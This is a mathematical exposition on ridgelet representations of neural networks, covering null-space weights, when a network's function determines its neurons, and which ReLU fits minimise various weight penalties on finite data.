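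f(x) = ∫ σ(z) P(x, z) dz

At each x, the weights contribute a function of z, P(x, ·), but the output is a single number. So the network computes zero exactly when P(x, ·) is orthogonal to σ for almost every x.

For a ridgelet density R[f; ρ], P is a product f(x)k(z), where k depends only on ρ. This explains why a single ridgelet function serves for every target. It also gives the complete null space. Choose an orthonormal basis e_1, e_2, … of the square-integrable functions of x and expand P in it, which gives P(x, z) = e_1(x)k_1(z) + e_2(x)k_2(z) + …. If the network computes zero, every k_i must be orthogonal to σ. Each term is the profile of a ridgelet density, so

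α = R[e_1; ρ_1] + R[e_2; ρ_2] + …, with A(σ, ρ_i) = 0 for every i

Every weight density for f is one ridgelet solution plus a sum of this form. The null space is therefore enormous: for each independent ρ with A(σ, ρ) = 0, it contains a copy of the entire space of square-integrable functions. (For ReLU, much of this freedom only moves weight between neurons that share a crease.)

The theorem relies on an extended definition of the network integral, and its assumptions allow even the constant activation σ = 1. An ordinary network with this activation can only compute constants, but the extended integral produces any square-integrable f by using weight densities for which the ordinary integral doesn't converge absolutely. The ordinary integral can also fail to converge absolutely for ReLU. So the list of solutions is complete, but some of them are not networks in the usual sense, and the list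 leaves out finite networks because point masses are not square-integrable.

### The solution with the smallest norm

To single out one solution, we can look for the smallest. The plain mean square of α does not work for activations such as ReLU, tanh or the Gaussian. By spreading the weight thinly over longer and longer vectors a, we can make the mean square as small as we like while still computing f exactly. Sonoda and colleagues therefore add a second term to the squared norm. In the version that covers ReLU, it is proportional to

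∫ ∫ (1 + z²)² |P(x, z)|² dz dx

which penalises weight on neurons that receive a large positive or negative number z.

With this norm there is exactly one smallest solution for each f. It is again a ridgelet density, R[f; σ∗]/c, with a particular ridgelet function σ∗ and a constant c that depend on the activation, the dimension and the norm. Any other solution is the smallest one plus a null density, and because the two parts are orthogonal, their squared norms add. If the activation is the standard Gaussian density, we can drop the factor (1 + z²)², and then the spectrum of σ∗ is explicit:

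C|ω|^d exp(−ω²/2) / (1 + C|ω|^d), with C = (2π)^(d−1)

For ReLU and tanh, finding σ∗ requires solving a fourth-order differential equation in ω.

The smallest solution is unique because the norm comes from an inner product and is therefore strictly convex. Total variation is not strictly convex, and at least three ReLU networks represent the Gaussian with the minimum total variation of 7.02. A different norm would select a different σ∗, so the smallest solution depends on the choice of norm as well as on f. Its uniqueness does not imply that training finds it.

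### A numerical example with tanh

Sonoda and colleagues test the formulas on f(x) = sin 2πx for x between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere, using tanh as the activation. Their ridgelet functions are derivatives of the Dawson function, which is exp(−t²) times the integral of exp(u²) from 0 to t. They scale the second and fourth derivatives so that A = 1, compute the two weight densities numerically, and evaluate the corresponding networks at 1,001 points.

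| Ridgelet function | Expected output | Root-mean-square error | Largest error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| second derivative | sin 2πx | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.010 |
| fourth derivative | sin 2πx | 7.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.006 |
| difference of the two | 0 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 0.010 |

The root mean square of the target is 0.71, so both networks reproduce it to about one part in a thousand, with visibly different weights. The first and third derivatives trivially give exactly zero, because they lead to equal weights at (a, b) and (−a, −b), where the two tanh neurons are negatives of each other. The difference in the last row has no such pairing, so its cancellation involves many neurons.

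An earlier calculation limited a and b to between −5 and 5 and scaled the two ridgelet functions wrongly, by factors of about 4.8 and 1.6. With those settings, even an accurate integration leaves a root-mean-square error of 0.24 where the output should be zero. The new calculation extends the range to 160 in each direction, equivalent to a grid of about 1.6 million neurons, and extrapolates the results from three ranges to an infinite range. The example confirms the formulas, but it involves no training, and a network of practical size would not have these weights by chance.

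For narrower networks, Maurey's sampling argument also works on a null density. If the density has total variation 1, each of the n sampled neurons gets an output weight of 1/n or −1/n. Some choice of neurons then gives a network whose root-mean-square output is at most √(E/n), where E is the average squared output of a single neuron on the data. For tanh, E is at most 1, so some network of 10,000 neurons whose absolute output weights sum to 1 has a root-mean-square output of at most 0.01.

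Giving n neurons random signs also makes them cancel at the rate n^(−1/2). The theorem adds that the sampled weights converge to the chosen null density instead of averaging out to zero. The cancellation is only approximate, and for a fixed list of distinct neurons there may be no nonzero choice of output weights that gives exactly zero.

### Functions stored in the null space

Null weights can carry information. Suppose a network computes f_0, and let f_1, f_2, … be other functions. Sonoda and colleagues choose ridgelet functions ρ_1, ρ_2, … that all satisfy A(σ, ρ_i) = 0 and whose functions k_i are mutually orthogonal in their norm. They then add R[f_1; ρ_1] + R[f_2; ρ_2] + … to the weights, and the output is still f_0. But for each i there is an activation τ_i such that A(τ_i, ρ_i) = 1, A(τ_i, ρ_j) = 0 for every other j, and τ_i gives zero on the smallest solution for f_0. If we replace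 σ with τ_i and keep the same weights, the network computes f_i.

The sum converges if the squared norms of the stored functions have a finite total. Otherwise, we can store smaller and smaller multiples of the functions, but this amplifies errors when we read them out.

A stored function can also appear in the output without a new activation. Adding the smallest solution for f_i − f_0 to the weights changes the output from f_0 to f_i and leaves the stored part unchanged. But this would work even if f_i had never been stored, so the evidence that the weights contain f_i comes from replacing the activation with τ_i.

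Sonoda and colleagues note that the change to the weights must be tailored to the function one wants to read, and that an arbitrary change may not reveal anything. They leave open whether any learning algorithm stores or retrieves functions in this way. Only the part of α orthogonal to the null space affects the output, but they point out that this alone does not give a bound on how well a trained network generalises. Such a bound would also have to specify the finite networks and relate the size of their weights to the norm used here.

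### Other architectures and infinite-dimensional inputs

The derivation needs only a Fourier transform on the input space and a change of variables that separates the target's frequency from the activation's. Sonoda and colleagues (2024) apply the same derivation to several other kinds of network.

The simplest case has inputs and weights that are whole numbers modulo a prime p. The integrals become finite sums, and because p is prime, we can still divide ξ by any nonzero ω. If we choose ρ to sum to zero, the formula represents every function on these inputs exactly as a finite network. Yamasaki and colleagues developed this version in 2023 for a quantum algorithm that computes the ridgelet transform.

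For convolutional networks, the method covers functions that respect the network's symmetry, such as those whose output shifts with the input image. Hyperbolic space has no inner product a·x, so the method instead uses a signed distance to a horosphere, the counterpart of a hyperplane. A neuron in a pooling layer applies its activation to k numbers at once, so it is constant on planes of dimension d − k, and integrals over these planes replace the hyperplane integrals. With k = 1 and unit directions, the pooling formula reduces to Ito's formula for step neurons and to the ReLU inversion formula.

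Some networks take whole functions as inputs, for instance to predict the solution of a differential equation from its initial state. The input space then has infinitely many dimensions, so there is no ordinary volume to integrate over, and the factor |ω|^(−d) in the admissibility condition has no meaning. *Constructive Universal Approximation by Infinite-Dimensional Neural Networks via Gaussian-Weighted Ridgelet Transform* integrates over the inputs using a Gaussian distribution instead of volume. It gives the weight vectors a mixture of Gaussians of all sizes, built so that stretching every vector by a factor ω multiplies the mixture by a fixed power of |ω|. The exponent can be any positive number, and it replaces d in the admissibility condition.

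Because of the Gaussian weights, synthesising the network returns a distorted version of f, and an additional operator has to undo the distortion. For targets with a known and sufficiently smooth Fourier density, the weights are explicit, and each admissible ρ gives a different set. If the activation has bounded slope and the weights have finite total variation and second moments, n sampled neurons achieve an error of order n^(−1/2) on any compact set of inputs. This rate doesn't depend on the input dimension, but the constant depends on the target and can be large. The paper doesn't provide an algorithm for computing the weights of a general target or a guarantee for learning them from data.

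## When a function determines its features

A ridgelet network can contain a very large amount of weight that has no effect on the function it computes, because its weight vectors may have any length. A ReLU network needs only unit weight vectors, and at most one even weight measure of finite total variation on the cylinder represents a given function on the whole space.

### Uniqueness on the whole space

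Suppose two even weight measures α and β, each with finite total variation, represent f up to an affine term. Ongie and colleagues prove that α = β. Let μ = α − β. The network with weights μ is affine, so its Laplacian, R∗μ, is zero. The remaining step is to show that zero is the only even measure that R∗ sends to zero.

Since R∗ is the adjoint of R, we have

∫ Rφ dμ = 0

for every smooth φ that decays fast enough. Now take any smooth, rapidly decaying, even function ψ on the cylinder. By Solmon's theorem, ψ is the Radon transform of

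φ = γ_d (−Δ)^((d−1)/2) R∗ψ

This φ may decay only like |x|^(−d), but that is fast enough to keep its integrals over hyperplanes bounded, because a hyperplane has dimension d − 1. Hence ∫ ψ dμ = 0 for every such ψ. These functions come arbitrarily close to every continuous even function that vanishes at infinity, so μ = 0.

The Laplacian of f also determines f up to an affine term, because a harmonic function with bounded slope on the whole space is affine. The partial derivatives of such a function are bounded and harmonic, so they are constant by Liouville's theorem. Therefore, for a network of finite total variation, the function (up to an affine term), its Laplacian and its even weight measure each determine the other two.

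Requiring the total weight to be finite rules out identities such as (x + y)² + (x − y)² = 2x² + 2y², which made the directions of a sum of ridge functions ambiguous. A quadratic profile has a constant second derivative, so a ReLU network needs the same weight at every offset to produce it, and the total weight over all offsets is infinite.

### What stays free

The even measure leaves the orientation and scale of each neuron open, and neurons that share a crease can still cancel up to an affine term. If the network has a free affine term, k neurons with different creases have 2^k possible orientations, all at the same cost. Without one, orientations can change only in groups, as in networks without offsets. Sonoda and colleagues give the condition for weight vectors a_j of any length. Turning around neurons with output weights c_j and offsets b_j leaves the function unchanged if the vectors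 c_j a_j add up to zero and so do the numbers c_j b_j. (A free constant makes the second condition unnecessary.)

A direction w is therefore identifiable up to its sign.

### Weight vectors of every length

The same result limits the null space of ReLU densities γ(a, b) over all vectors a. Write a = rw with |w| = 1 and b = rt. Then max(0, a·x − b) = r max(0, w·x − t), and the change of variables contributes another factor r^d. The density on the cylinder is therefore

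β(w, t) = ∫ r^(d+1) γ(rw, rt) dr, with r from 0 to infinity

If ∫∫ |a||γ(a, b)| da db is finite, β has finite total variation and the uniqueness theorem applies to it. If a ReLU density then computes zero, the even part of its β must be zero. Its neurons therefore cancel only with neurons that share their crease, apart from the few conditions that make the affine terms cancel.

For tanh there is no such collapse. A tanh neuron is an exact mixture of steeper ones:

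tanh(t) = (1/π) ∫ tanh(2t − c) / cosh(c) dc

Differentiating both sides in t and taking Fourier transforms verifies this. The derivative of tanh(t) has the transform πω/sinh(πω/2), and that of tanh(2t) has (πω/2)/sinh(πω/4). Their ratio is 1/cosh(πω/4), which is the transform of the mixing density with the offsets measured in units of t. So a single neuron with weight vector w computes the same function on the whole space as a continuum of neurons with weight vector 2w. Both representations have total variation 1, so minimising total variation does not favour either one.

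A tanh function is a constant plus a mixture of step functions, so a tanh network f of finite total variation is also a step network with a finite measure m on the cylinder. The gradient of f is the back-projection of the vector-valued measure w·m. Since R∗ is injective, this gradient determines the odd part of m, which is the only part that affects a step network beyond a constant. Hence f determines the sum of all its ridge functions in the directions w and −w, up to constants, but not how steep the individual neurons are.

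### A hidden pattern inside the disc

The uniqueness proof uses the values of f everywhere, but data usually come from a bounded region. Domingo-Enrich and Mroueh show that uniqueness on such a region still fails when we consider only even measures on the hyperplanes that cross it.

Their example is for two inputs. Let w have angle θ, and give the neurons with −1 < b < 1 the weight density cos 4θ, the same at every offset. The integral of |cos 4θ| over the circle is 4 and the offsets have total length 2, so the total variation is 8. At a point x in the unit disc, w·x lies between −1 and 1, and the neurons with direction w add up to

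∫ (w·x − b) db = ½(w·x + 1)², with b from −1 to w·x

As a function of θ, this contains only the frequencies 0, 1 and 2, so its integral against cos 4θ is zero. The network therefore computes zero at every point of the disc.

Outside the disc, some directions have w·x > 1. All of their neurons are on and add up to 2w·x, which is no longer quadratic. At distance r > 1 and angle φ, working out the integral gives

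f = −(4/15) (r² − 1)^(5/2) r^(−4) cos 4φ

The network grows very slowly just outside the disc. Its largest value at radius r is about 0.004 for r = 1.1 and 0.26 for r = 2, and grows like 4r/15 for large r.

The example is a continuous version of the quadratic identity above. At 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, cos 4θ equals 1, −1, 1 and −1. If w is the unit vector in each of these directions, the four squares (w·x)², multiplied by these signs, sum to zero. On the disc, a quadratic profile needs only a finite range of offsets, so its cost is finite.

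### The structure theorem

Domingo-Enrich and Mroueh extend the example to a ball of radius R in any dimension d ≥ 2. Let Y be a spherical harmonic of degree k, and let m be a non-negative whole number with the same parity as k and m < k − 2. Then the density

Y(w) b^m, for |b| < R

computes zero throughout the ball. The proof is the calculation for cos 4θ again. Integrating over b gives a polynomial in w·x of degree m + 2, and as a function of w it is orthogonal to every harmonic of higher degree. Linear combinations of these densities also compute zero, and so do their weak limits, which may be measures without a density. Since k can be any large number, the null space is infinite-dimensional. Domingo-Enrich and Mroueh conjecture that it contains nothing else.

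The case m = k − 2 narrowly misses the condition. For d = 2, the density cos 2θ on the same range of offsets computes

(π/4)(x² − y²)

inside the unit disc. The total weight of the creases through each point of the disc is zero, but the function is a saddle. So both steps of the whole-space argument break down on a bounded region: R∗ is no longer injective, and a harmonic function with bounded slope need not be affine. With one input, the ambiguity disappears, because there are no harmonics of degree 2 or more on two points. There f″ on an interval gives the total weight at every crease inside it.

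We can also see the ambiguity as a choice of how to extend f outside the ball. If f is zero on the ball, extending it by zero gives no weights, while extending it by the formula with cos 4φ gives the density cos 4θ. Domingo-Enrich and Mroueh single out one measure by also prescribing its integrals against functions Y(w) b^m, and the prescribed values depend on f outside the ball.

The ambiguity does not affect isolated neurons. Suppose an even measure computes an affine function on the ball but has a point mass on a hyperplane H that crosses the ball. Any other hyperplane meets H in a set of zero area, so at almost every point of H, the other hyperplanes through that point have total measure zero. The function's slope across H would then jump at those points by the mass on H, which is impossible because an affine function has constant slope.

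Any two even measures that represent the same finite network on the ball therefore differ only by a measure without point masses, which adds its own total variation to that of the point masses. So if a finite network's creases are distinct and all cross the ball, that network is the representation on the ball with the smallest total variation, up to orientation.

### Connected minima

In 2018, Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. found paths of nearly constant loss between separately trained networks. Domingo-Enrich and Mroueh suggest that null measures might explain this. If all the data lie in the ball, we can sample a finite network from a null measure and add any moderate multiple of it to a trained network with little change in the loss.

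For the density cos 4θ, drawing n neurons at random and giving each an output weight of 8/n or −8/n produces a network whose root-mean-square output on the disc is about 4.3/√n. With 10,000 neurons, this is about 0.043, even though the absolute values of the output weights add up to 8.

Domingo-Enrich and Mroueh say that the idea needs more work. It gives directions in which one can leave a minimum with little increase in loss, but that alone doesn't show that training ends at networks these directions connect. If the width may double, a simpler way to connect two networks that compute the same function is to place them side by side, then fade out the output weights of one while fading in those of the other. The function stays the same throughout because it is linear in the output weights. Null measures describe how the end points of such a path can differ.

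### Nearly equal functions

Even on the whole space, uniqueness requires exact knowledge of f, because the inversion multiplies the component of f at frequency ω by |ω|^(d+1). Adding a Gaussian spike of height 0.001 and width 0.001 to the three-dimensional Gaussian exp(−|x|²/2) changes the function by at most 0.001. But by the scaling law for the R-norm, the weights of the spike have total variation 7.02 × 0.001/0.001 = 7.02, the same as those of the original Gaussian.

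The amplification is somewhat milder in the mean-square sense. An error of frequency ν in f produces an error in the density √γ_d · ν^((d+3)/2) times as large. For ν = 100, this factor is about 110,000 in three dimensions and 1.8 billion in ten.

Limiting the total variation does not remove the problem. The two averages of |w·x| over 20 directions both have R-norm 2, and they nearly agree on the unit disc even though they share no direction. They nearly agree because their weights first differ at angular degree 40, where the multiplier for networks without offsets is only 2/1,599.

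A bound on the weights does give a weaker kind of stability. Suppose a sequence of networks with total variation at most V converges to f on every bounded region. Some subsequence of their even measures then has a limit, in the sense that the integrals of any continuous function that vanishes far out on the cylinder converge. This limit represents f up to an affine term, and by uniqueness no other even measure does, so the whole sequence converges to it. The weight averaged smoothly over a patch of hyperplanes is therefore stable. In the example with 20 directions, the amount of weight in a broad sector is reliable even though the exact angles are not.

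### Finite tanh networks

A finite network cannot contain the mixture that made the steepness of a tanh neuron ambiguous. Sussmann proved in 1992 that the function a finite tanh network computes determines the network's weights, up to two symmetries, provided that no network with fewer neurons computes the same function. We can reorder the neurons, and we can flip the signs of a neuron's weight vector, offset and output weight together, since tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). With k neurons, this gives 2^k · k! choices of parameters, all describing the same features.

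The poles of tanh in the complex plane provide a short proof. Along a line in the input space, each neuron has the form a·tanh(st − c). If we let t be complex, its poles lie at

t = (c + iπ(m + ½))/s, for every whole number m

A neuron's poles closest to the real axis are at height π/(2|s|), so the steepest neuron has poles that less steep neurons cannot cancel. If the line is in general position, two neurons are equally steep only when their weight vectors agree up to sign, and their different offsets then separate the poles. The height of the steepest neuron's poles gives |s|, their real part gives c/s, and the strength of the singularity gives a/s. After subtracting this neuron, we can find the next steepest in the same way, and repeating the process along other lines gives the complete weight vectors.

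Because tanh is analytic, the values of f on any small open set determine these poles, so a bounded region causes no ambiguity in principle. In practice the poles are hard to see from real inputs. Replace the integral in the mixture formula by a sum over whole numbers:

tanh(t) ≈ (1/π) Σ tanh(2t − j)/cosh(j), with j from −12 to 12

The two sides differ by at most 0.001 for every t. One neuron with weight vector w can therefore compute almost the same function as 25 neurons with weight vector 2w, even though Sussmann's theorem implies that each network can be identified exactly from its function.

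### Reading a ReLU network from its kinks

The features of a ReLU network with one hidden layer are easier to recover. We can follow f along a line until its slope changes at a crease, then measure the gradient on both sides. Crossing the crease from the side where w·x < b changes the gradient by a·w. This change gives the direction and the output weight, and the position of the crease gives the offset. Several lines will find all the creases in a region. A crease outside the region can't be detected from f inside it, unlike a distant tanh neuron.

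The orientations are still unknown, because reversing a neuron changes the gradient on both sides of its hyperplane by the same amount. If we first choose them arbitrarily, the reconstruction differs from f by an affine function v·x + c. If the original network had no linear term, we then have to reverse a set of neurons whose vectors a_i w_i add up to −v. For weights in general position, there is only one such set. If the vectors a_i w_i are linearly independent, we can find it by solving linear equations. With more neurons than inputs, the obvious method is to try up to 2^k sets.

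The function alone therefore determines the orientations of most finite networks without a linear term, but the orientations are much harder to compute than the creases.

### The distribution of hidden weights

People often look for features in a histogram of hidden weight vectors. This histogram is never identifiable from f alone. Let p(w, b) be the density of neurons on the cylinder, scaled to total 1, and let A(w, b) be their average output weight in a suitable normalisation. The function depends only on the product

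α(w, b) = A(w, b) p(w, b)

so halving the number of neurons in one place and doubling their output weights changes nothing. Welper (2026), in *Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks*, proves this for any activation. If p is the distribution of hidden weights in one representation, we can replace it by any distribution q that is positive wherever p is, and multiply each output weight by p/q.

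A network with evenly spread hidden directions may therefore still have preferred features, because its output weights may be almost zero in most directions. Conversely, a cluster of hidden directions may compensate for small output weights. The total variation does not determine which of these arrangements a network has, because it depends only on α.

The choice of p affects how well finitely many neurons can approximate f. Welper's example is ½√x for x near zero. With m equally spaced creases, the error of a piecewise linear approximation falls like 1/m, but placing more of the creases near zero, where the function is steepest, improves the rate to 1/m².

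For random neurons there is an explicit optimum. If we draw n neurons from p and give them the matching output weights, the expected squared error is

(∫∫ α² N²/p dw db − ‖f‖²)/n

where N(w, b) is the root-mean-square size of the neuron before we multiply it by its output weight, and ‖f‖² is the mean square of f. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best p is proportional to |α|N, which makes every neuron's contribution to the output equally large. Welper calls this equidistribution and proves an approximate version for local minima of the expected loss in deeper networks. A network that satisfies this rule exactly would let us recover p from α and the distribution of inputs, but then the rule supplies the extra information that f lacks.

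### Deeper networks

Radon inversion does not carry over directly to networks with two or more hidden layers, because a neuron in a later layer is generally not a ridge function. The pyramid function has an infinite R-norm, even though a network with two hidden layers computes it exactly.

In 1994, Fefferman extended the result for tanh to networks of any depth, for weights outside an exceptional set. His proof also uses poles. Near a pole of a first-layer neuron, the input to the second layer tends to infinity and passes close to infinitely many poles of tanh. The second layer's poles therefore accumulate at the first layer's poles, and the third layer's at the second's. This pattern determines the number of layers, their widths and all the weights, up to reordering and sign changes.

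Rolnick and Kording showed in 2020 how to recover a ReLU network from the creases in its function. The crease of a first-layer neuron lies along a hyperplane, and the crease of a second-layer neuron bends wherever it crosses one of these hyperplanes. If the second-layer neuron receives the output of first-layer neuron i with weight u_i, its crease is perpendicular to the sum of u_i w_i over the active neurons i. Crossing the crease of neuron i adds or removes u_i w_i, so once we know w_i, the bend gives u_i up to a common scale. Repeating this layer by layer recovers the network, provided that enough creases are visible and cross each other.

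Cryptographers have developed similar attacks on networks they can only query. In 2020, Carlini and colleagues recovered a digit classifier with 100,000 parameters from about three million queries. For wide layers, their method had to search through the possible combinations of neuron orientations, of which a layer of 256 neurons has 2^256. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed this exponential search and applied their method to a network with eight hidden layers of that width. These attacks need very precise outputs because they locate creases exactly instead of fitting a function to noisy values.

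Recovery can also fail for exact outputs. The usual network for the pyramid has 2d neurons in its first layer, all along the coordinate axes. But for any c ≥ 1, the pyramid also equals

max(0, 1 − c − 2 max(0, x_1) − … − 2 max(0, x_d) + max(0, x_1 + … + x_d + c))

Where x_1 + … + x_d ≥ −c, the last first-layer neuron is active and the outer bracket equals 1 − |x_1| − … − |x_d|. Everywhere else the bracket is at most 1 − c, which is negative for c > 1, so the output is zero, as f is there. This network has only d + 1 neurons in its first layer, and for d ≥ 2 the weight vector of the last one points along a diagonal. That neuron's crease lies where the second layer is off, so f has no kink there, and we can vary c above 1 to move the crease without changing f.

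We can also replace x_1 by −x_1 throughout, since the pyramid is symmetric. For d = 2, the extra feature then points along (−1, 1) instead of (1, 1). Both networks have three first-layer neurons and compute the same function on the whole plane. With one hidden layer, a free affine term can leave only the orientation of a neuron undetermined. Here the affine term has to come from another neuron, whose direction f does not determine.

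In some other networks, the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling. Phuong and Lampert proved in 2020 that such networks exist for every shape whose layers never widen from one to the next, and Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick proved the same in 2023 for every shape in which no layer is narrower than the input. Neither theorem covers all weights. In experiments at random initialisation, Grigsby and colleagues found that other ways to change the weights without changing the function become more common as networks get deeper and less common as they get wider.

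## What a finite data set leaves undetermined

A training set gives the values of f at N points, and infinitely many functions take those values. A penalty on the weights narrows the choice to the functions with the smallest R-norm, which is the least total variation with which a ReLU network can represent a function when affine terms are unpenalized. Several functions can have this minimum R-norm but different creases.

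### A finite network among the cheapest fits

Let x_1, …, x_N be the inputs and y_1, …, y_N the labels. If the labels are exact, we look for the function with the smallest R-norm that satisfies f(x_i) = y_i for every i. If they are noisy, we minimise a loss plus a multiple of the R-norm. Either way we search over infinite-width networks, but there is always a minimiser of finite width. Parhi and Nowak (2020) prove this in *Banach Space Representer Theorems for Neural Networks and Ridge Splines*. If the inputs do not all lie on one hyperplane, at least one minimiser is an affine function plus a ReLU network with at most N − d − 1 neurons.

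For exact labels, a geometric argument gives this number. If we ignore affine terms, the functions with R-norm at most 1 form a convex set. Its extreme points (those not halfway between two other points of the set) are the single neurons with output weight 1 or −1, much as the extreme points of the diamond |x| + |y| ≤ 1 are its corners on the axes. Keeping only each function's values at the N inputs, again ignoring affine terms, gives a convex set in N − d − 1 dimensions whose corners still come from single neurons. If we enlarge this set until it just reaches the labels, they lie on a flat face of dimension at most N − d − 2. By Carathéodory's theorem, every point of such a face is a weighted average of at most N − d − 1 corners.

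Parhi and Nowak's own proof is harder, partly because the cylinder is infinitely long and standard existence arguments do not apply. They also show that training a finite network by minimising its squared weights solves the infinite-dimensional problem once the network has at least N − d − 1 neurons, and that extra neurons cannot lower the penalty.

In the older representer theorem for kernel methods, the minimiser is unique and is a sum of kernel functions centred at the inputs, so the labels affect only the coefficients. In a ReLU network, the labels also affect where the creases go. Parhi and Nowak warn that there may be several minimisers, including some with many more neurons. In 2023, Bartolucci and colleagues proved another representer theorem using reproducing kernel Banach spaces. In these spaces, f(x) still depends continuously on f, but the norm need not come from an inner product.

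With a strictly convex loss such as squared error, all minimisers agree at the data points and can differ only elsewhere, because averaging two that differed at a data point would lower the loss.

### Four points

Take one input and the data (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 3). Two networks that fit exactly are

max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 2)

and

2 max(0, x − 1.5)

Both networks have a total change in slope of 2. No fit can have less, because the average slope is 0 between the first two points and 2 between the last two, so the slope has to rise by at least 2. The networks have no crease in common, and at x = 1.5 their outputs are ½ and 0.

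We can get from one to the other by splitting a neuron. Suppose a neuron has output weight a and a crease between two neighbouring inputs, a fraction t of the way from x_i to x_{i+1}. We replace it with a neuron of weight (1 − t)a whose crease is at x_i and another of weight ta whose crease is at x_{i+1}. This leaves the total weight and the output at every input in the data set unchanged. In the example, t = ½ and a = 2.

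The minimum-norm fits to the four points are exactly the networks whose creases all lie between 1 and 2, have positive weights summing to 2, and have a weighted mean position of 1.5. Spreading the weight evenly over this interval gives an infinite-width network whose graph follows the parabola (x − 1)² there. The data therefore determine the total weight and its mean position, but not the number of creases or their individual positions.

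Splitting every neuron in this way eventually gives the function that joins the data points with straight lines, so for one-dimensional input that function is always among the minimum-norm fits. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak, 2024) states that, for a single output, it is the only one unless it bends in the same direction at two neighbouring data points. Such bends are common. They occur in samples from any strictly convex curve, and in samples from a network with an isolated crease strictly between two data points, provided there is more data on both sides.

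A fifth point at x = 1.5 can make the minimizer unique, depending on its label. If the label is 0, the only minimizer has a single crease at 1.5, and if it is ½, the only minimizer has creases at 1 and 2. If the label is ¼, the minimizer is still not unique, but the ambiguity is confined to two narrower gaps, one on each side of 1.5.

For several inputs, *Minimum-Norm Interpolation in Weighted Variation Spaces* (2026) bounds the error on the unit ball of the fit with the smallest weighted total variation. The bound depends on the largest gap between data points, and the paper gives a matching lower bound. Dense data thus determine f on the ball. By the result of Domingo-Enrich and Mroueh, f then determines the isolated neurons whose creases cross the ball, up to orientation, but not weight spread over a continuum of creases.

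The usual guarantees about performance on new data also do not help us choose among the fits with the smallest total variation. Parhi and Nowak bound the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs. For inputs of length at most C/2, their bound is 2BC/√N plus a contribution from the affine term, where B is the largest total variation in the class. This bound is the same for both networks in the example.

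### Penalising offsets merges creases

If the squared-weight penalty includes the offsets, a neuron with a unit direction costs |a|√(1 + b²) instead of |a|. Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, show that for one input and a free affine term, the cost of a function becomes

∫ √(1 + x²) |f″(x)| dx

where a crease counts as a point mass in f″. The factor √(1 + x²) is strictly convex, so its value at a mean position is lower than its average over separate positions. Splitting a neuron therefore raises the cost, and merging neurons lowers it. The table compares three fits to the four points.

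| Creases | Total variation | Cost with offsets penalised | Sum of square roots of the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| weight 1 at x = 1 and at x = 2 | 2 | 3.650 | 2 |
| weight 2 at x = 1.5 | 2 | 3.606 | 1.41 |
| weight 2 spread evenly from 1 to 2 | 2 | 3.620 | infinite |

The fit with a single crease is the best of all fits, including those not in the table. Boursier and Flammarion prove that the slope of the best fit at each input lies between the slopes of the two adjoining straight segments, so the best fit in this example must have total variation 2.

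The margin depends on the choice of origin. If we shift the four points 100 units to the right, the difference between the first two networks drops from 0.045 to about 0.0000002, because √(1 + x²) is almost a straight line far from zero.

Boursier and Flammarion prove that, for every data set with one input variable, the minimiser is unique and has at most N − 1 creases. It also has the fewest creases of any exact fit, unless the data contain six or more consecutive points, no three in line, for which the segments joining neighbouring points form a convex or concave curve. Boursier and Flammarion give a counterexample with six such points. For binary classification with one input variable, the minimiser always has the fewest creases. They leave open what minimisers look like with several input variables or without the free affine term.

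They also trained networks with 200 hidden neurons on a small data set. When the penalty included the offsets, the final function had two creases, the fewest that can fit the data. When the penalty left the offsets out, the creases were scattered, and the function had a clear extra bend at zero.

Penalising the sum of |a_i|^p for some p between 0 and 1 also favours fewer creases. Two creases of weight 1 have a total penalty of 2, while one crease of weight 2 has a penalty of only 2^p. Nakhleh and Nowak (2025), in *Global Minimizers of $\ell^p$-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that for networks with a single input variable, every minimiser of this penalty also has the smallest total variation and needs at most N − 2 neurons. The set of crease weights is unique for all but finitely many p, and for small enough p the minimiser has the fewest possible creases.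 How small p must be depends on the data, and they know of no efficient way to compute the threshold. If the joined dots bend in the same direction at no more than two consecutive inputs, as in the four-point example, any p between 0 and 1 is small enough.

With several inputs, Nakhleh and Nowak penalise each entry of the weight vectors separately. For small enough p, the minimisers then have the fewest nonzero parameters. A weight vector along a coordinate axis has fewer nonzero entries than one along a diagonal, so this penalty, unlike total variation, favours some directions over others.

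The sparsest fit can have the wrong features. If the four points came from the network with creases at 1 and 2, minimizing either penalty would give a crease at 1.5, which the original network doesn't have.

### Several outputs split them again

Suppose a network has D outputs that share its hidden neurons. Each neuron then has a vector v of output weights and, after the usual rescaling, adds the length |v| to the regularization penalty. A neuron that contributes with weight 1 to two outputs adds √2, whereas two separate neurons, one for each output, would add 2.

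Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023), in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*, use this difference to show that the penalty encourages outputs to share neurons. If two neurons are similar enough and contribute to different outputs, replacing one with a copy of the other lowers the loss plus penalty. How similar they must be depends on the data and the strength of the penalty. Shenouda and colleagues also prove a representer theorem in which the number of neurons is at most the smaller of N² and ND, so it never exceeds N² however many outputs there are.

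With one-dimensional input, sharing neurons across outputs nearly always removes the ambiguity. If a neuron with output weights v is split as before, and the network already has a neuron with output weights u at x_i, the merged neuron there adds |u + (1 − t)v| to the penalty. This is less than |u| + (1 − t)|v| unless u and v point in the same direction, so splitting usually lowers the penalty. Nakhleh and colleagues prove that the network that joins the data points with straight lines is the only fit with the smallest penalty, unless the vectors of slope changes at two neighbouring inputs are nonzero and point in exactly the same direction. With two or more outputs and random data from a continuous distribution, this exception has probability zero.

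For example, suppose the four inputs also have a second set of labels, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The slopes of the two outputs change by (1, 1) at x = 1 and by (1, −1) at x = 2, so joining the data points with straight lines gives a penalty of 2√2, about 2.83. If the first output used a crease at 1.5 while the second kept its creases at 1 and 2, the penalty would be 4. The network with the smallest penalty therefore has creases at 1 and 2, even if the second set of labels is unrelated to the first. If the second labels were all zero, the original ambiguity would return.

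A network that joins neighbouring training points with straight lines has creases only at training inputs, so its creases reveal where the data points were, whatever function produced the labels. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026) mentions other work from 2026 that uses the structure of minimum-norm networks for provable attacks on the privacy of training data.

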